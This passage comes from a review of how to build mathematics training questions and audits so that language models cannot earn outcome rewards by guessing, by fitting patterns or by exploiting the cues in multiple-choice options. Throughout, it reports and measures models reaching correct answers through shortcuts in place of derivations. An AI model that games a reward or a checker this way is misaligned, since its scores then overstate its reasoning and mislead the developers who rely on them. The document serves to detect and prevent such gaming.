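and if N is a million, there are about 10¹⁸ choices, too many to list. But the solver can calculate the probabilities for 5, 6 and 7 people, which are 1/6, 1/10 and 1/15, and notice that the denominators are triangular numbers. A larger N blocks enumeration and leaves pattern guessing open. It would be better to choose a question whose first few cases suggest a wrong rule or no rule.

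All 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard versions. The accuracy of o1-mini, an OpenAI model, was 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones. Much of this fall may be due to harder mathematics. The researchers inspected 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% to memorised methods or assumptions that no longer applied. The experiment therefore supports changing a problem's structure to expose reliance on memorised methods or assumptions, but the fall in accuracy doesn't measure how often models had used shortcuts on the original problems.

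### Evidence that the format matters

In *CHAMP*, Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024) noticed the problem in an earlier generation of models. They assembled 270 contest problems and, where they could, rewrote proof problems as questions with short answers. For example, they turned a proof that n⁴ + 4ⁿ is never prime for n > 1 into a question about how many n from 1 to 99 make it prime, to which the answer is 1.

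The rewritten questions show that a large or symbolic answer can still be easy to guess. One asks how many n from 101 to 1,000 satisfy an inequality, and the answer is all 900 of them. Another asks for the smallest value of √(ab + bc + ca)/∛(abc) for positive a, b and c. A solver can get the answer, √3, immediately by setting all three variables to 1.

To measure guessing, Mao and colleagues chose one standard answer for each type of question: "no" for yes/no questions, 0 for numbers, the sum of all the variables for expressions, and "none" for lists of solutions. These four answers scored 33.0% overall, compared with 28.5% for GPT-3.5 with an ordinary prompt.

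They also marked the full solutions to a sample of problems. GPT-4 Turbo gave the correct final answer 56.7% of the time but a fully correct solution only 22.4% of the time. The researchers thought yes/no questions were especially prone to this inflation and gave examples, but their comparison doesn't separate the answer types, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the format.

Ren and colleagues compared more recent models across several benchmarks. Using an automatic judge, they found shortcuts in 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a physics benchmark that asks for formulas, and in 42% on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. They suggest that integers and named objects are easier to search for than formulas. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference, because PHYBench is among the hardest of the benchmarks they compared.

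In the main text they call this pattern suggestive and not causal, although an appendix makes a stronger claim. The caution is right because the two benchmarks differ in subject as well as format. Within Humanity's Last Exam, the judge flagged 41.3% of mathematics solutions and 26.9% of physics solutions, so much of the difference between the benchmarks may come from the subject. The judge also misses more shortcuts in physics, where it found 58% of those that experts had identified, compared with 76% in mathematics.

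False alarms partly offset these misses. In the solutions that experts marked, the judge's overall rate was 22.4% in physics and 43.9% in mathematics, compared with the experts' 26.5% and 45.9%. Correcting the two benchmarks' rates by the same ratios would raise them from 16% and 42% to about 19% and 44%. The judge's errors therefore probably don't explain the gap between the benchmarks, but the difference in subject might.

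These rates include solutions with wrong answers, so they measure how often models try shortcuts rather than how often the shortcuts earn credit. Among correct answers from three leading models on contest and expert-level problems, about 21% in mathematics relied on a shortcut, compared with about 5% in physics. Ren and colleagues note that the formulas models assert in physics are usually wrong. This is consistent with formulas being harder to guess correctly, but a fair test would ask for the same result in both formats.

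### Matching the format to the question

The best choice depends on what the derivation naturally produces and on which shortcut is most likely.

| Result of the derivation | What to ask for | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| A large integer | The integer, or its remainder on division by 1,000 | Search, or a pattern from small cases |
| A small count | The objects themselves | A complete list without a proof that it is complete |
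| A fraction or an expression with roots | The exact value, or an integer that keeps its parts separate | Rejected equivalent forms, or a hint about the form |
| A general relation | A formula, checked at random values | A remembered or fitted formula |
| Results from separate steps | All of them, in a fixed order | More slips in sound attempts |
| A proof | The two correct proofs among six | A 1 in 15 chance of guessing |
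| A value that a short program can find | The same quantity for much larger numbers | A pattern from small cases |

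## Multiple-choice questions: drop, convert or improve the options

Many mathematics training questions come from multiple-choice exams and contests. A developer can drop these questions, convert them into open questions, or keep the format and write better distractors (wrong options). Dropping them is simplest but loses data. Converting them keeps the mathematics and removes the options, though some questions make no sense without them. Keeping the format retains every question, and a well-chosen distractor can catch a solver who makes a common mistake.

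### What dropping costs

The Kimi Team and the Reflection Team both dropped multiple-choice questions from their pools. How much of a source is lost this way varies a good deal. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about 250,000 training questions selected from some 643,000. More than 117,000 of the original questions (about 18%) were multiple-choice. Over 80% of these came from one very large collection of Chinese school exams, which still supplied more than 60,000 open questions. In a small collection of American contest questions, however, 72.7% were multiple-choice.

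Filters also remove some open questions by mistake. Albalak and colleagues used two filters to find multiple-choice questions. One was a program that deleted phrases such as "rectangle ABCD" and then looked for the labels A, B, C and D in order. The other was a language model that judged each question separately. In MATH, whose questions are normally open, the program flagged 1,046 questions and the model flagged 386. The researchers had set the filters to miss as few multiple-choice questions as possible, and they expect that better filters could recover thousands of open questions.

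### Rewriting a question without its options

To recover some of the lost questions, Albalak and colleagues had Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model, convert each one in four steps:

1. The model identifies the mathematical topic and the facts that the question needs, then plans how to remove the options and what form the answer should take.
2. It rewrites the question according to this plan.
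3. It judges the result. The new question must not offer a short list of answers, change or omit information, or depend on the old options, and it must make the form of the answer clear.
4. It checks that the earlier steps produced everything they should have, such as the form of the answer.

One original question asked for the sum of the prime factors of 2010 and gave 67, 75, 77, 201 and 210 as options. The new version asks for the same sum as a single integer, without options. Since 2010 = 2·3·5·67, the answer is 77.

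Another conversion failed. The question gave two different positive numbers x₁ and x₂ and a number a between 0 and 1, and defined

y₁ = (x₁ + a·x₂)/(1 + a) and y₂ = (x₂ + a·x₁)/(1 + a).

The solver had to say whether x₁x₂ was greater than, equal to or less than y₁y₂. The model's new version asked for one of the symbols >, < or =, so the third step rejected it as still multiple-choice. A better conversion would ask for the difference y₁y₂ − x₁x₂, which is

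a(x₁ − x₂)²/(1 + a)².

This formula is positive, so it settles the original comparison, and it is much harder to guess than one of three symbols.

The four steps produced 88,983 questions. To check whether these were solvable, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B attempt each question eight times and the larger model attempt it three times. They kept a question if at least one attempt matched the reference answer, unless Llama-3.1-8B was right all eight times. That left 48,698 questions, and the collection's general filters cut this to 47,010, about 40% of the original multiple-choice questions. For over half of the new questions, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate is below 40%.

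The solvability check removes many questions with wrong reference answers, but among the hardest questions it also tends to keep those with guessable answers and discard those without. If neither model can derive the answer to a question, and each attempt has a 10% chance of hitting it by luck, at least one of the 11 attempts will match it 69% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, this happens only 1% of the time. A developer who uses the check should also run an answer-only probe on the converted questions.

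### Questions that depend on their options

Some questions are incomplete without their options. In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, a method for training on mathematics and other subjects together, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) removed the options from general-knowledge questions but discarded questions of this kind, such as one about filing taxes that begins "Which of the following ways". They also discarded open questions with answers longer than ten words, because such answers are hard to check with rules.

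When Guo and colleagues reproduced this filter for a comparison, they had a model look for phrases such as "which of the following", "except" and "all of the above", questions that ask for the best description, and figures that appear only in the options. In mathematics, such a phrase alone is a poor guide to whether a question needs its options. For example, "Which of the following is the sum of the prime factors of 2010?" can be answered without them.

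"Which of the following is prime: 91, 119, 127 or 133?" has no single answer without its options, because there are infinitely many primes. A developer could instead ask for the only prime between 114 and 130, which is still 127. But a solver who rules out multiples of 2, 3 and 5 is left with 119, 121 and 127, and has a one in three chance of guessing correctly. The same tests rule out none of the four original options, so this solver would have only a one in four chance on the multiple-choice question.

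### Building new questions from the options

The options can also supply material for new questions. For *FEVO*, a training method for financial reasoning, Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 turn multiple-choice questions into open ones. The model kept the necessary information from the original question and built one of the options into the new one, so different options could produce different questions.

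Rules and models then checked that each question made a single clear request, had an answer that was easy to compare with a reference, was solvable, and contained all the context a solver needed apart from common professional knowledge. The final training set contained about 32,000 questions, including several thousand mathematics questions from an existing collection.

The same idea works for the earlier question in which the roots of x² − 13x + c = 0 differ by 3 and the options for c are 30, 36, 40 and 42. Putting c = 36 into the equation gives a new question, "How far apart are the roots?", with the answer 5. The other wrong options, 30 and 42, give two more. But these questions are easier than the original, because the solver only has to factor a quadratic, not find its constant term from a condition on the roots. More questions from the same source may therefore mean less practice at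 the skill the original tested.

Pang and colleagues converted multiple-choice questions to stop their model from earning rewards by guessing. Their final model did well on financial tests, but they did not train a comparable model on the original questions, so the effect of the conversion is unknown.

### What conversion does to training

Akter and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on the same mixture of subjects, once with the options of the multiple-choice questions and once without them. When the options were removed, average accuracy rose from 55.66% to 56.87% over seven tests, and from 68.50% to 70.80% on the two mathematics tests.

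This is weak evidence about mathematics. The gain came from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 65%, a difference of two questions on a 40-question test. On the larger test, MATH-500, accuracy fell slightly, from 77.0% to 76.6%. The mathematics questions in the training mixture were also open-ended in both runs, so the experiment shows only that removing options from questions on other subjects did little or no harm to mathematics accuracy.

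For questions that keep their options, a smaller experiment in the same paper found that asking for only the option's letter gave an average accuracy of 54.50%. The average was 53.30% when the model also had to write out the option, where a strict text comparison penalised small differences in wording. Only general subjects benefited, since the mathematics average was 63.35% with letters and 63.60% with full options.

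### How the options affect the guess rate

The case for keeping the options rests mainly on the work of Guo and colleagues, whose division of rewards into sound and spurious ones appeared earlier. They also split up the guess rate itself. For a question with n options, it is

g = (1 − λ)s + λ/n.

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of random guessing, which contributes λ/n because each option is equally likely. The remaining weight, 1 − λ, belongs to choices that follow some preference, and s is the probability that such a choice is correct (not the share of sound rollouts). The value of s is high when the distractors are obviously wrong, because even a model that reasons badly will avoid them, and low when they match common mistakes.

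Suppose that λ is 0.4, s is 0.3 and there are four options. Then

g = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4/4 = 0.28.

If s stays the same, increasing the number of options to ten lowers g to 0.22, and no number of options could bring it below 0.18 in this example. Keeping four options but finding distractors that lower s to 0.1 brings g down to 0.16. Guo and colleagues did not estimate λ or s separately, so the formula is useful for thinking about options but not for predicting the guess rate.

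They measured how often a model reached the correct option through flawed reasoning, using a language model to judge sampled responses and people to verify its judgements. Going from two to ten options cut the rate of such responses from 24.1% to 9.5%. In a separate comparison on medical questions, improving the distractors cut it from 26.0% to 11.0%. These rates are presumably shares of all responses, so they don't show what fraction of the correct answers were false positives. Harder options may also have reduced the number of correct answers.

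### More options or better ones

To see how the number of options affects training, Guo and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects in which most questions have ten options. They made versions with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 options by removing distractors at random, trained two models on each version, and tested every trained model on all five. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two extremes:

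| Model | Options in training | Test with 2 options | Test with 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 80.27 | 52.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 76.98 | 58.61 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2 | 77.61 | 46.66 |
| Qwen2-7B | 10 | 68.68 | 50.07 |

Each model did better on the format it had trained on. Averaged over all five tests, Llama scored 65.78% after training with ten options and 63.06% after training with two, while Qwen scored almost the same with either, 58.75% and 58.86%. Cutting flawed but rewarded responses by more than half therefore did not reliably produce a better model. The models partly learned the format itself. After training with two options, both favoured the labels A and B on ten-option questions, even though the correct answers were spread evenly over all ten labels.

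Distractor quality had a clearer effect. The researchers sampled eight answers to each question from a model and defined a distractor's strength as the share of wrong answers it accounted for. They then reduced every question to the correct option and one distractor. After training with a random distractor, Qwen2-7B scored 46.66% on the ten-option test, compared with 39.87% after training with the weakest one. Llama's score fell from 52.44% to 49.36%. Training with weak distractors also led to shorter responses, and the models soon answered many questions correctly every time, so those questions gave GRPO no training signal.

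Choosing the strongest distractor gave much smaller gains. Accuracy was 46.98% for Qwen and 53.22% for Llama, less than one percentage point higher than with a random distractor, so most of the benefit came from avoiding distractors that nobody would choose.

### Improving distractors step by step

Guo and colleagues turned these findings into a procedure they call Iterative Distractor Curation. It leaves the question and the correct option unchanged and works on the distractors as follows:

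1. The model that the developer intends to train answers the question several times. Any distractor that it chooses at least once counts as effective and stays.
2. If there are too few effective distractors, a generator model writes new ones. Those that attract at least one wrong answer join the list.
3. Once the list is full, the generator writes one new candidate per round. It replaces the weakest distractor if it attracts a larger share of the wrong answers.
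4. After seven rounds, the program chooses the version with the most effective distractors. If several versions tie, it takes the one that the model answers correctly least often. Original distractors fill any empty places.

For about 10,000 medical questions, the procedure took roughly an hour and a half on eight H200 processors, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training. Distractors that a model wrote for itself worked about as well as those written by a larger model.

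A new distractor may be correct. In 5,000 of the medical questions, a separate check caught 652 candidates with the same meaning as the right answer, such as "thiamine" where the answer was vitamin B1. This check is essential because the model will often choose a correct answer hidden among the distractors, which makes it look like an excellent distractor. In mathematics, a computer-algebra program can recognise that √2/2 and 1/√2 are equal, but it can't help when the reference answer is wrong. The true answer may then be the distractor that the model chooses most often, and the procedure would keep it and go on penalising the model for choosing it.

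The researchers trained on the improved questions and compared the result with three kinds of conversion. They removed the options from every question, removed them only where the question still made sense, or had a model rewrite the question. The figures are average accuracies, in per cent, on five medical tests:

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.39 | 48.63 |
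| Original options | 40.89 | 49.45 |
| All options removed | 40.83 | 50.46 |
| Unsuitable questions dropped, options removed | 40.89 | 50.91 |
| Rewritten by a model | 40.36 | 50.49 |
| Improved distractors | 42.62 | 51.90 |

The paper's headline gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points are relative to the untrained models. Improved distractors added 1.73 points for Qwen and 2.45 for Llama over training on the original options, and 1.73 and 0.99 points over the best form of conversion.

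A table of repeated runs, meant to show that the gains over the original options are stable, may have a mislabelled baseline. Its averages for the original options, 39.33% and 48.59%, are almost exactly those of the untrained models in the main results. The repeated runs with improved distractors varied by only about a quarter of a point, so the smaller gains are probably real too, but the table doesn't establish them.

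Four of the five tests were multiple-choice, which favours a model trained on that format. The fifth, PubMedQA, asks for a short answer, but the only possible answers are yes, no and maybe. On that test, improving the distractors worked better than all three forms of conversion for Qwen, but worse than all three for Llama.

### Would better distractors work for mathematics?

Guo and colleagues did not test mathematics separately. Their questions came from medicine and law, except in the experiments on MMLU-Pro. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters. In the law experiment, improved distractors raised accuracy from 68.32% to 71.05%, but the test contained only about 100 questions.

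In mathematics, unlike medicine, a solver can often test an option by calculation, and no distractor prevents this. In the question about the quadratic, a solver who forgets to square the difference between the roots writes 169 − 4c = 3 instead of 169 − 4c = 9 and gets c = 41.5. This would be a strong distractor, because a solver who made this mistake would find their answer among the options. With the original options, they would see that 41.5 was missing and look for the error. But a solver who substitutes each option into the equation would still reject 41.5 and choose 40.

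Open answers are also easier to check in mathematics than in medicine, where a diagnosis can have several names, because a program can usually compare two numbers or formulas. If the quadratic question is open, the checker rejects 41.5 even if nobody anticipated that mistake. Converting to an open question is therefore the better first choice when the answer is a definite value, provided that the value is hard to guess. Improving the distractors makes more sense for questions that need their options, such as those that ask which of several arguments is valid.

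### Testing the options without the question

In an options-only test, a model sees the options but not the question. If it chooses correctly more often than chance, something about the options gives the answer away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to choose from the options alone, then tested it on separate questions. It chose correctly on 39% of questions in MMLU, a widely used test with four options per question, where chance is 25%, and on 41% in MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%.

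MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder to guess, and a language model wrote many of its additional distractors. But a solver who learned to use cues in the options could guess the answers to its ten-option questions about as easily as if each had two or three equally plausible options. Mathematics questions can contain similar cues. Suppose the options are 6√3, 6√2, 3√3 and −6√3. Each of the last three differs from 6√3 in one respect but from the other two in two respects. A solver who knows that question writers often make distractors by altering the right answer will choose 6√3.

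A score above chance proves that right and wrong options differ in some way that the model can detect, but not that a model uses this difference when it is also given the question. The score also depends on the model and its training. Without special training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues therefore treat the trained model's score as a lower limit on how much the options reveal about the answer. That score is more relevant to a training set, since an outcome reward could teach a model the same cues.

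An options-only test can't detect back-solving or many kinds of elimination, because these require the question. A set of questions can therefore still be guessable when a model scores at chance on that test.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, separates superficial cues from cases in which a model infers the missing question. Three leading models saw only the options, chose an answer and then guessed the question. Another model, acting as judge, compared the guess with the original. The toolkit reports a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models chose correctly 83% of the time, but only 6% of the questions counted as having shortcuts. The best judge agreed with human labels 82% of the time.

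This refinement helps less with numerical options. Nobody could infer the question about the quadratic from 30, 36, 40 and 42, so a model that picks 40 by luck will almost certainly fail to guess the question, and the toolkit will report a shortcut. With five equally plausible options, lucky picks alone could get up to 20% of a set flagged. A developer should compare the reported rate with this figure before concluding that the options are flawed.

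Distractors written by models can also introduce new flaws. Balepur and colleagues compared MMLU-Pro with the original MMLU and found that the share of questions with implausible distractors had risen from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct option from 10% to 22%. In one question, the right answer was "zero" and a distractor was "does not change", which meant the same thing. These figures come from automatic judges, but they are a good reason to inspect a sample by hand after any attempt to improve the options.

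### Comparing answers with and without options

Chandak and colleagues also measured how much the options distort results in mathematics. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the hardest questions in MATH, once as open questions and once with options, and used a rule-based checker to mark the open answers. They compared the two sets of marks using Scott's π, which is 1 when the marks are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

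Agreement between multiple-choice and open-answer results was only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but could not produce the right answer without seeing the options. Showing the model each option separately and asking whether it was correct raised agreement to 0.43. Accuracy with this method was about 50%, close to the 52% for open answers, but the model was often right on different questions. An average can therefore look accurate even when individual marks are wrong, and a training reward depends on the individual marks.

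The researchers recommend answer matching instead, in which the model answers the open question and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as the reference. On the MATH questions, even a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached an agreement of 0.97 with the rule-based checker, compared with 0.72 for a much larger model that judged the answers without seeing the reference.

Answer matching, like conversion, has difficulty with questions that need their options. When preparing two general tests for it, the researchers had to discard more than half of the questions because they were too vague or allowed several answers. They also did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for instance by giving a vague answer or listing several possibilities. That risk is greater in training, because rewarding answers that fool the matcher makes them more likely. Most mathematical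 answers don't need a matcher, because a rule-based checker can compare them and reject any boxed answer that contains more than was requested.

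## Checking correct answers for a missing derivation

Better questions lower the guess rate, but not to zero, and a developer who trains on someone else's questions may be unable to change them. The developer can still check the rewarded solutions and count how many contain a derivation. There are usually far too many for people to read, so researchers have experts read a sample, calibrate a language model against the experts' verdicts, and use the model to check the rest.

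### The audit step by step

The study by Ren and colleagues, which supplied the three tests for a shortcut, is a good template. Adapted to a set of training questions, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random sample of solutions with correct final answers. With 200 solutions and a true false-positive share of 20%, the estimate will fall within about 5.5 percentage points of the truth 19 times out of 20.
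2. Hide the reference answer and the checker's verdict from everyone who reads the solutions. A reader who knows that an answer is right may forgive a gap in the argument.
3. Have experts label some of the solutions. They need written guidelines that say what counts as a legitimate method.
4. Have a judge model label the same solutions, and revise its prompt until it agrees with one part of the expert labels. Keep the other part for a single final test.
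5. Report how many of the false positives found by experts the judge misses, and how many sound solutions it wrongly flags.
6. Run the judge on the full set and calculate derivation-adjusted accuracy.

Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest and expert-level questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They included solutions with wrong answers so they could also measure how often models try shortcuts. They chose 300 solutions from three of the models for 21 experts to label, with one expert per solution. They used 180 of the labels to revise the judge's prompt and 120 to test it.

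The judge is a panel of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which decides by majority vote. With a single model, the results would have depended heavily on that model's strictness. On one sample of 300 solutions, GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%, while Gemini and Claude flagged about 26% each. When one of the three models wrote the solution, only the other two vote, and both must agree to flag it.

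### From accuracy to derivation-adjusted accuracy

If A is a model's accuracy and f is the share of its correct answers that are false positives, its derivation-adjusted accuracy is

D = A·(1 − f), so f = (A − D)/A.

Claude Opus 4.7 answered 42.0% of the questions correctly. The panel flagged about 21% of those correct answers as shortcuts, and excluding them lowers the score to 33.1%.

The table gives the results for all eleven models, in per cent:

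| Model | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 38.0 | 21.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 41.7 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 34.8 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 37.5 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 40.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 33.1 | 21.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 30.1 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 15.8 | 19.0 |
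| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 11.0 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 44.1 |

After the adjustment, GPT-5.5 falls from first place to third, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from fifth to second. Part of Gemini's rise may come from the voting rule, because the panel flags an outside model's solution if any two of the three judges agree, but a panel member's solution only if both other judges agree.

The samples are also small. Each model contributed about 320 solutions. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7 is based on roughly 29 flags among 135 correct answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 28% from sampling error alone. GPT-4.1 had only about 33 correct answers.

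### How often shortcuts succeed

The same figures give a rough guess rate for real solutions. The panel flagged 20.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's solutions for shortcuts, and 8.9% of all its solutions were both flagged and correct. This means 43% of its flagged solutions were correct, compared with 42% of the others. GPT-4.1 took shortcuts far more often, in 60.4% of its solutions, but only 7% of those were correct.

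If Claude's rates held during training, derivations would earn an outcome reward only slightly more often than shortcuts on questions like these. The comparison is imperfect because a model may take shortcuts mainly on questions where they are likely to work. Still, 43% is far higher than blind guessing could achieve on open questions, which suggests that a strong model's shortcuts are well-informed guesses.

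### How far to trust the judge

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labelled solutions, but a judge that called every solution clean would have agreed on 65%. Among the 293 solutions in the published error counts, experts found 103 shortcuts. The panel caught 63 of them (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions (17%).

Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower limits because the panel's misses outnumber its false alarms. This is correct for the labelled sample, where 35% of solutions were shortcuts. When a model takes fewer shortcuts, the panel has fewer to miss and more clean solutions to flag by mistake. With these error rates, the panel would overestimate the share of shortcuts whenever the true share was below 30%.

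There are two simple ways to correct the 21.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, and they disagree. Experts confirmed 66% of the panel's flags and found shortcuts in 20% of the solutions that it passed. If the same held for Claude's correct answers, the true share would be

0.212 × 0.66 + 0.788 × 0.20 = 30%.

Alternatively, suppose that the panel still catches 61% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 17% of clean solutions. If the true share is t, then

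0.61t + 0.17(1 − t) = 0.212,

which gives a t of about 10%. Derivation-adjusted accuracy would be 29% under the first assumption and 38% under the second.

The second assumption is doubtful, because the labelled sample deliberately included many solutions that an earlier judge had flagged, and these probably raised the rate of false alarms. It also can't hold for Gemini, whose rate of 8.2% is below the 17% that false alarms alone would produce. One result supports the authors' reading. When they applied a correction of the first kind to the earlier judge's results for three leading models, the estimated rate rose in all three subjects. But nobody has published the panel's error rates on correct answers alone. An auditor who needs a reliable figure for one model should have experts label a random sample of that model's correct answers.

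The earlier judge's errors show that a judge has to check a solution's claims and recognize a proof by cases. In one solution, the model said it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23²·1,867. In many of its other misses, the judge accepted assertions that looked like reasoning. It also wrongly flagged some solutions, including complete case-by-case proofs that it mistook for brute-force searches.

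Only one expert labeled each solution, so the labels don't show how often two experts would have agreed. The experts also found that about 3% of the questions had a wrong reference answer or conditions that nothing could satisfy, and two of these questions had caused false alarms.

### Harder questions and newer models

Shortcuts are rare on easy questions. On textbook problems and the two lowest levels of MATH, the panel flagged 2.2% of solutions, compared with 28.3% on contest questions and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. For mathematics alone, the rates were 0.5%, 38.3% and 41.3%. These figures include solutions with wrong answers.

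They also exaggerate the effect of difficulty, because only strong models answered the easy questions, while weaker models such as GPT-4.1 also answered harder ones. When Ren and colleagues counted only the strongest current version of each model family, the rate still rose sharply with difficulty, from 2.2% to 16.1% and then 26.3%.

To see whether newer versions take fewer shortcuts, the researchers gave the same questions to successive models from three families. They used one judge from outside each family, so the levels are comparable within a family but not between families:

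| Family | Versions | Solutions flagged, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5, 39.1, 37.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7, 14.9, 13.4 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3, 43.2, 20.4, 35.2 |

Every new version took fewer shortcuts than the one before, except Claude Opus 4.8. That model was also less accurate than its predecessor, and its shortcuts mostly led to wrong answers. In the main set of solutions, the panel flagged 38.2% of its work, compared with 20.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Among correct answers, the rates were 23.7% and 21.2%. The increase was entirely in solutions with wrong answers, which an outcome reward does not credit. An audit of a training set should report the rate among correct answers separately.

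### Wrong steps and missing steps

A program that checks a solution line by line for mistakes appears to be a poor substitute for the judge. Ren and colleagues tried one on 109 correct solutions with shortcuts and 117 without. It flagged 85% of the solutions with shortcuts, but also 53% of those without. They report a precision of about 42%, meaning that about 42% of the solutions it flagged relied on a shortcut.

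The published counts imply a higher precision, 93 out of 155, or 60%. Precision also depends on how common shortcuts are. With the same error rates, it would be 42% if 31% of correct solutions used a shortcut, and 30% at the 21% shortcut rate reported for Claude Opus 4.7. Whichever figure is right, the checker is a poor detector of shortcuts.

The reason is that a shortcut often contains no false statement. A solver who finds n = 19 by trial in the digit-sum question can get every line right without ruling out other values. A numerical search that repeatedly halves an interval can have no errors and still contain none of the algebra the question was meant to test.

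Conversely, a sound derivation can contain a false line that doesn't matter. In Mang and colleagues' example, from the question about a point that moves in rounds of three steps, one model correctly proved that the point starts and ends at (−7, −1). It then checked this by calculating each position and once wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). A step checker should flag that line, as Mang and colleagues do, but the model had already established the answer.

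### Why estimates range from almost none to nine in ten

Other studies report very different rates of faulty reasoning behind correct answers. In 2022, Google researchers estimated that about 8% of the correct MATH answers from their model Minerva had faulty reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) called the mismatch between answers and reasoning on MATH-500 "extremely low" for every model tested. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that most correct answers to the olympiad-style inequality problems in its IneqMath set came with unacceptable solutions.

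The table compares these results with those of Mang and colleagues, whose annotators read 859 correct solutions by two 4-billion-parameter models. The shares for their work and for IneqMath are calculated from the published counts and accuracies.

| Questions | Models | Judge | Correct answers without an acceptable derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Several | Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a reference solution | "Extremely low" |
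| MATH | Minerva | People | About 8% |
| MATH-500, sample | Two small models | People | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | The same | People | 41% |
| OlympiadBench, sample | The same | People | 53% |
| Contest and expert-level | Claude Opus 4.7 | Three-model panel | 21% |
| IneqMath | o3 | Five specialised judges | 43% |
| IneqMath | Grok 3 mini | The same | 92% |

Question difficulty explains much of the variation in false-positive rates. The same annotators found false positives almost four times as often on OlympiadBench as on MATH, and Ren and colleagues' panel flagged only one of 200 solutions to easy mathematics questions. A very low rate for capable models on MATH-500 is therefore believable, but it is weak evidence about the rate on harder questions.

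Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute their result to the large number of possible answers in mathematics, which makes it hard to reach the right one through invalid reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate was much higher on OlympiadBench than on MATH, even though OlympiadBench answers are at least as varied and small integers are common in MATH. Their argument works better for the task they mainly studied, where a model picks the better of two responses and justifies its choice. A blind guess on that task is right half the time, and 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed justifications.

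The judge's instructions also matter. Wang, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each solution with a reference solution. Mang and colleagues gave the same model only the reference answer and asked it to look for errors, logical flaws and imprecise points, with a list of six types of fault. On their MATH sample, it flagged 94 of 316 solutions with correct answers, while people rejected 44. Across all four test sets, it missed 9 of 304 false positives but wrongly flagged 93 of 555 sound solutions. A judge told to look for imprecise points will find many, though the instructions can't account for the whole difference between the two studies, because their solutions came from different models.

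### Strict standards and selected questions

The high rates on IneqMath come from both its subject and its strictness. One of its training problems asks for the largest C such that, for all real a, b and c,

√(a² + (1−b)²) + √(b² + (1−c)²) + √(c² + (1−a)²) ≥ C.

A solver who sets a = b = c = 1/2 gets 3√2/2 immediately, and this is the answer. The derivation has to show that no other values give less. Since √(x² + y²) is never below (x + y)/√2, the left side is at least

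[(a + 1 − b) + (b + 1 − c) + (c + 1 − a)]/√2 = 3/√2 = 3√2/2.

Many inequality problems can be answered correctly without a derivation. In one set of 200 test problems, about half ask which relation holds between two expressions and offer six options. Choosing at random is right 17% of the time, and always giving the most common answer is right 26% of the time.

Sheng and colleagues passed a solution only if its final answer was correct and four separate judges found no generalisation from examples, logical gap, improper rounding or arithmetic error. Requiring the judges' approval as well as a correct answer lowered Grok 3 mini's score from 71.5% to 6.0%, o1's from 62.5% to 8.0% and o3's from 37.0% to 21.0%. The judges agreed well with people on 80 solutions, but their errors accumulate because a solution must satisfy all four. If each judge independently failed 5% of sound solutions, about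 19% of sound solutions would fail at least one check. Most responses were also capped at 10,000 tokens, and a higher cap raised o3's score with the judges included to about 31%. The models date from early 2025, so the figures are better evidence about inequality problems than about current models.

Mang and colleagues' test of leading models can't give a general rate of false positives, because they chose questions likely to produce them. They used 32 questions on which their small model had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a sound solution. People then read one solution per question from each leading model and found false positives in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Stronger models can therefore also reach right answers to these questions through unsound solutions. The annotators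 noted that o4-mini's solutions were very short, so some of its missing steps may have been missing only from the write-up.

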